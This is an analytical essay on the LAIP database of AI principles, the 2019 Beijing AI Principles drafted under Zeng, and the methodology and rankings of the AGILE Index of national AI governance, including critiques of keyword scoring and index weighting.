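Dotan doubts that anyone will find a single core set of AI principles. Reviewers choose different documents and methods, so they arrive at different themes. Looking for what the reviews have in common would not help, because someone would still have to choose which reviews to include and how to combine them.

This argument is less persuasive for headings than for their content. Gornet and colleagues found five themes in all the earlier reviews they discuss: privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety. All five are LAIP topics. To get this result, they had to count Jobin's non-maleficence as safety and combine accountability with responsibility, though they say the two have different meanings. A short list of common headings therefore seems achievable, but it would leave most disagreements unresolved.

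Dotan's second objection, about power, is that even if researchers found a core, it would reflect the few people who wrote the documents, most of them in North America and Europe and, according to Hagendorff, most of them men. Dotan also asks which institutions speak for the people AI affects. The geographic figures support the objection.

Jobin and colleagues found no documents from Africa or South America apart from those of international bodies. AlgorithmWatch lists one from South Africa and none from Latin America. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, 58 of the 200 documents come from the United States and seven from Latin America. The collections also repeat gaps in earlier ones, because Corrêa's team started *Worldwide AI Ethics* from LAIP and AlgorithmWatch, and Gornet's team included only documents that earlier work had cited.

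LAIP's original 27 documents include none from an organisation based in Africa or Latin America. It covered East Asia better than some larger reviews did. Five of the 27, or 19%, came from Japan or China, while the 84 documents in Jobin's review included five from Japan and South Korea, or 6%, and none from China. But Asian documents enter LAIP's keyword analysis only in English, and translation can distort them. Gornet and colleagues excluded unofficial translations for this reason. Their example is the word usually translated as "harmony", which has moral associations in English that the original writers may not have intended.

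Dotan's first objection has less force against the combined framework that Zeng and colleagues proposed, because that framework includes even the points that only one document makes, rather than just a common core. Building it does not require knowing which themes are most common, so disagreement between reviews matters much less.

The same difficulty arises when principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues note that larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" does not say who should decide between such demands, which is close to Dotan's concern.

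Their position does little to answer the second objection, because combining documents cannot add the views of people who wrote none of them. LAIP would first have to widen its collection, and looking harder for the same kind of document may not be enough. Corrêa and colleagues argue that Africa has a debate on AI ethics, but in forms their search did not cover. They point to academic papers, data protection laws in 17 of the African Union's 55 member states, and a national AI strategy in Mauritius. LAIP's 2018 rules required explicit principles for AI in general, so they would have excluded most of this material even if LAIP's makers had found it.

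## The Beijing AI Principles and Zeng's later governance platforms

On 25 May 2019, five months after the LAIP paper went online, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the Beijing AI Principles, with Zeng as lead drafter. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute.

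China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reported that the alliance's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode wrote that the companies themselves had endorsed the principles, but only the alliance appears on the institute's list. TechNode also dates the release to 28 May, the date of China Daily's report.

The principles have semi-official status. TechNode noted that the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, had neither written nor endorsed them, though the science ministry backs BAAI and very likely approved the text. Nesta, an innovation foundation, says the ministry backed the principles themselves, which BAAI drafted after consulting several groups. China's national principles are a separate document, which Zeng's 2020 slides date to 17 June 2019. China Daily gives their title as *Governance Principles for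 the New Generation Artificial Intelligence: Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

The Beijing document has fifteen points in three parts:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Research and development (7) | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share |
| Use (3) | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training |
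| Governance (5) | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

Each point is a short paragraph. Some are fairly specific. "Informed-consent" says there should be ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens, and "Optimizing Employment" recommends caution over applications that could have a huge effect on jobs. Most of the verbs are mild, and many points say only that people should "consider" or "encourage" something.

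### Did LAIP shape the draft?

The Beijing document closely follows two of the LAIP paper's three recommendations, on safety and on planning for AGI and superintelligence. Under "Control Risks", developers should keep making AI systems more robust, reliable and controllable. "Long-term Planning" encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It shares the phrases "long-term planning", "strategic design" and "potential risks" with the AGI recommendation in the 2018 LAIP paper.

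The match with the third recommendation, on harmony, is weaker. "Harmony and Cooperation" uses Zeng's phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis", but the harmony it describes is between people. It recommends cooperation across disciplines, sectors and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race" and to share experience of governing AI. None of the fifteen points treats humans and future AI together as living systems, as the LAIP paper had proposed. "For Humanity" remains human-centred, with AI research expected to serve humanity and conform to human values. Where the document covers more than people, as in "Do Good", it adds the environment.

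In his slides, Zeng presents harmony among races and countries alongside harmony between humans and AI. He draws on the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, and includes the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" The motto fits LAIP, which links documents without merging them. But he also describes *wa* as putting a harmonious community ahead of personal interests, which leaves open how much an individual should have to give up for that harmony.

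LAIP and the Beijing AI Principles have the same leader and partly matching content, and LAIP came first, but this does not show that Zeng's team used the database to write the principles. Someone who had published three recommendations in December would probably have repeated them in May anyway. A drafting note, an early version with references to LAIP entries or a statement by Zeng would settle the question, but none seems to be available in English or Chinese. The principles do not mention LAIP, and TechNode, which discusses both, does not connect them beyond their author.

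### Scoring the principles with LAIP's own method

LAIP's coverage rule, which counts a topic as soon as one of its keywords appears, gives the following result for the English text:

| Topic | Exact keywords found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | humanity, beneficial, well-being, dignity, freedom, education | Several points |
| Collaboration | cooperation | Harmony and Cooperation |
| Share | share, equal | Open and Share; Harmony and Cooperation |
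| Fairness | discrimination | Be Ethical |
| Transparency | transparency | Be Ethical |
| Privacy | privacy, informed | For Humanity; Informed-consent |
| Security | security | Control Risks |
| Safety | safety, controllability | Control Risks |
| Accountability | None, only "accountable" and "responsible" | Be Ethical; Be Responsible |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence | Long-term Planning |

Exact keywords therefore match nine of the ten topics, for a score of 90%. The tenth, accountability, counts only if its expanded list contains "accountable" or "responsible". It probably does, since both published lists consist of word forms like these. That would raise the score to 100%, which only one of the 27 documents from 2018 achieved.

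The score depends heavily on how much of the document's text goes into the database. LAIP usually included little beyond the titles of principles, and these fifteen titles alone contain exact keywords for only four topics: Humanity, Share, Privacy and Collaboration. The same document could therefore score anywhere from 40% to 100%.

Deleting two sentences would reduce the exact score from nine topics to five. Fairness and Transparency rely on one sentence in "Be Ethical", and Security and Safety rely on one in "Control Risks". The sentence in "Be Ethical" begins "This may include", so the document gets credit for two topics from measures it only offers as options.

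In contrast, "Optimizing Employment" and "Subdivision and Implementation" contain no keywords. Removing both would leave the score unchanged, although the first is among the document's more unusual points and the second is its only point about putting principles into practice.

A full score is a sign of breadth, and it is very easy to get. A code consisting only of the sentence "We value humanity, cooperation, equity, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability and superintelligence" would score 100% without committing anyone to anything. To judge a code's quality, a reader would have to ask who must do what, how others could check it, and what happens if nobody does it. The Beijing principles contain few answers to those questions.

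### Criticism in 2019 and the work on implementation

TechNode made much the same complaint, saying the Beijing document had no concrete steps for implementation and calling it "yet another list of feel-good sentiments". It still thought the document had more substance than the principles the OECD had published days earlier, and praised it for naming AGI and superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an academic review, found that China's principles lacked legal force, as did guidelines elsewhere. Nesta, however, credited the document with an applied approach.

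TechNode also criticised the principles over surveillance. It pointed to the state's Skynet and Sharp Eyes camera programmes, and to a 2018 paper in which researchers with Chinese state funding described AI models that could identify ethnicity. In the month the principles were released, Alibaba brought its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras. TechNode accepted that the principles were probably written in good faith, but found them hard to take seriously in that setting.

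This objection is fair about the document's influence, but not about its content. Applied literally, "Informed-consent" would rule out much mass surveillance. But the text does not mention surveillance, the police or the state, and it names nobody who could enforce the principle against them. LAIP's scoring for Privacy does not help here.

Later work addresses part of the complaint about implementation. The document itself recommends more detailed guidelines for particular fields. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reviewed Chinese projects to develop technology for governing AI and described the results as preliminary. Zeng's institute also built a tool for assessing individual AI projects. None of this work deals with state surveillance.

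### From documents to projects and cases

That tool, AI Governance Online, lets a team enter its research project, product or service and get an automated report on possible technical, ethical and social risks, with relevant cases and suggestions, according to *Projects*, the institute's list of its platforms. A developer can use LAIP to find which documents mention privacy, whereas this tool is meant to show whether the developer's own product has a privacy problem. The institute's description gives no assessment questions, user numbers or examples of a product that changed as a result, so it is unclear how well the tool works.

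The AI4SDGs Think Tank is a public repository of AI projects that help or harm progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Including harmful projects makes the collection more useful than a list of success stories. The institute rates each project, but the quality of the ratings depends on a scheme that the description does not explain.

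The Cultural Interactions Engine is the closest to LAIP in design, though it has nothing to do with AI principles. It links sites on UNESCO's World Heritage List to show how cultures are connected and how they differ. The institute describes LAIP in nearly the same terms, as a way to find common links among documents while keeping what is unique to each.

The AI Carbon Efficiency Observatory uses published research and projects to assess whether the benefits of AI models and applications justify their carbon emissions. It reflects the concern for nature in "Optimizing Symbiosis" but otherwise seems to have only its makers in common with LAIP. There is no sign that AI Governance Online or the AI4SDGs Think Tank uses LAIP's documents or topics. They matter to the later history mainly because they supplied data for the team's largest project, an index of how countries govern AI.

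### The AGILE Index

In February 2024, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries: the G7, the five original BRICS countries, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States came first with 72.3 out of 100, China second with 68.5 and South Africa last with 34.4. The latest edition appears to be *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 40 countries and ranks China ahead of the United States.

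| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 4 February 2024 | 8 July 2025 (pre-release version) |
| Countries | 14 | 40 |
| Dimensions | 18 | 17 |
| Indicators | 39 | 43 |
| First and second | United States, China | China, United States |
| Main source on national principles and laws | Survey with help from local experts | Desk research on public data |
| AI papers counted as being about governance | 3–4% | About 14% |

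Both editions have four "pillars": how developed a country's AI is, the environment for governing it, the instruments the country has adopted, and how effective they are. The team puts each statistic on a common scale, averages the indicators into dimensions and the dimensions into pillars, then averages the four pillars. The basic conversion is

$$\text{score}=50+25\times\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the country's figure, $\mu$ the average of all the countries and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Both reports call $\sigma$ the "variance", but the worked example in the 2024 edition uses the standard deviation. It counts important machine-learning systems, with an average of 32.1 and a standard deviation of 67. China had 44 such systems, so its basic score was 50 + 25 × (44 − 32.1)/67, or about 54.

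One very large value, such as the 255 American systems in this example, leaves the other countries' scores close together. To spread them out, the team sets aside the highest scores and repeats the calculation for the rest. This raised China's score from 54 to 65 and lowered the score of Russia, which has one system, from 38 to 11. Many scores also depend on the average of the countries included, so a country's score can change between editions when the team adds other countries, even if nothing in that country has changed.

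The index grew out of an idea in the Beijing AI Principles more than out of LAIP. Its stated design principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". This is almost the same as the 2019 point "Adaptation and Moderation", under which governance measures should match AI's "development status" without hindering its proper use. But averaging the pillars does not test whether governance matches development. A country that scored 50 on all four pillars would get 50 overall, and so would one that scored 90 on development, 10 on instruments and 50 on the other two, even though its governance lagged far behind its development. The 2025 edition partly makes up for this by sorting countries into types, including "Governance Shortfallers" such as Ireland and Israel.

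LAIP's subject has only a small place in the index. One yes-or-no indicator records whether a government has issued AI principles. It makes up one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars, so its weight is

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{7}=\frac{1}{28}\approx 3.6\%.$$

The number of AI incidents, by comparison, determines one of the two dimensions in its pillar, or 12.5% of the total score. More incidents mean a lower score. The count covers reported incidents, which AI Governance Online and three other databases collect. In the 2024 edition, the United States accounted for 67% of the incidents involving the 14 countries. Some of that surely reflects how much AI Americans use, but a country whose press reports fewer failures will also look safer than it is.

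The one direct link to LAIP is in the 2024 edition, where Zeng and colleagues sorted research papers by ten of the platform's topics and credited LAIP in a footnote. LAIP had by then added an eleventh topic, sustainability. Security, safety and collaboration were the most common topics in the papers, while long-term AI and accountability each appeared in under 1%.

The later edition still has the old problem with keywords. In 2024 the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" and "ethics", then used language models to help remove irrelevant papers. For 2025 it counted any AI paper with a term such as "privacy" or "transparency" in its title. The governance share rose from 3–4% to about 14%, but the new method also gives 10.4% for 2020, so most of the increase comes from the change in search method, not a change in research. A purely technical paper on privacy-preserving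 machine learning would now count as governance research.

### China's move to first place

Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall to second place mainly to more lenient policy on AI legislation, and give the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI as an example. Their own method makes this hard to accept. Suppose the repeal cut the score for comprehensive AI law from 100 to 50. That score is one of three indicators in its dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, so the overall score would fall by only

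$$\frac{50}{3\times 7\times 4}\approx 0.6\ \text{points}.$$

Even a fall from 100 to zero would lower the United States' score by about 1.2 points, and it had led China by 3.8. The methods appendix also contradicts the explanation, since it uses the United States as its example of a country that has a comprehensive law in force and scores 100. The new countries, indicators and data sources may well have affected the order more.

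China's National Science and Technology Major Project funded both editions, and Beijing's science and technology commission helped to fund the second. The 2024 edition ranked the United States first under the same national grant, so the funding alone does not explain the result, though it is still a reason to want outside checks. According to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US*, Fudan University also assessed 40 countries, on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, and ranked China second to the United States. The two rankings use such different measures that neither can confirm or refute the other.

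The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists AGILE alongside established indices from Stanford University and Oxford Insights, which is evidence that AGILE has attracted attention, not that it is accurate. An offshoot of the framework, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), assesses how ready countries are to deal with AI's risks.

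### Where Zeng works now

The institutions behind these projects have changed since LAIP. The 2025 edition of AGILE still lists Zeng as a professor at the Institute of Automation, and also as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). By then, Zeng also directed the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment and had founded the Center for Long-term AI. Lu was at Beijing-AISI, and Huangfu remained at the Institute of Automation.

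The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, names Zeng as a co-lead and appears to give two affiliations for him, Beijing-AISI and the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China. He may therefore have left the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but a contributor list is not enough to establish that. Beijing-AISI is the safest current affiliation to cite because it appears in both the 2025 and 2026 reports.
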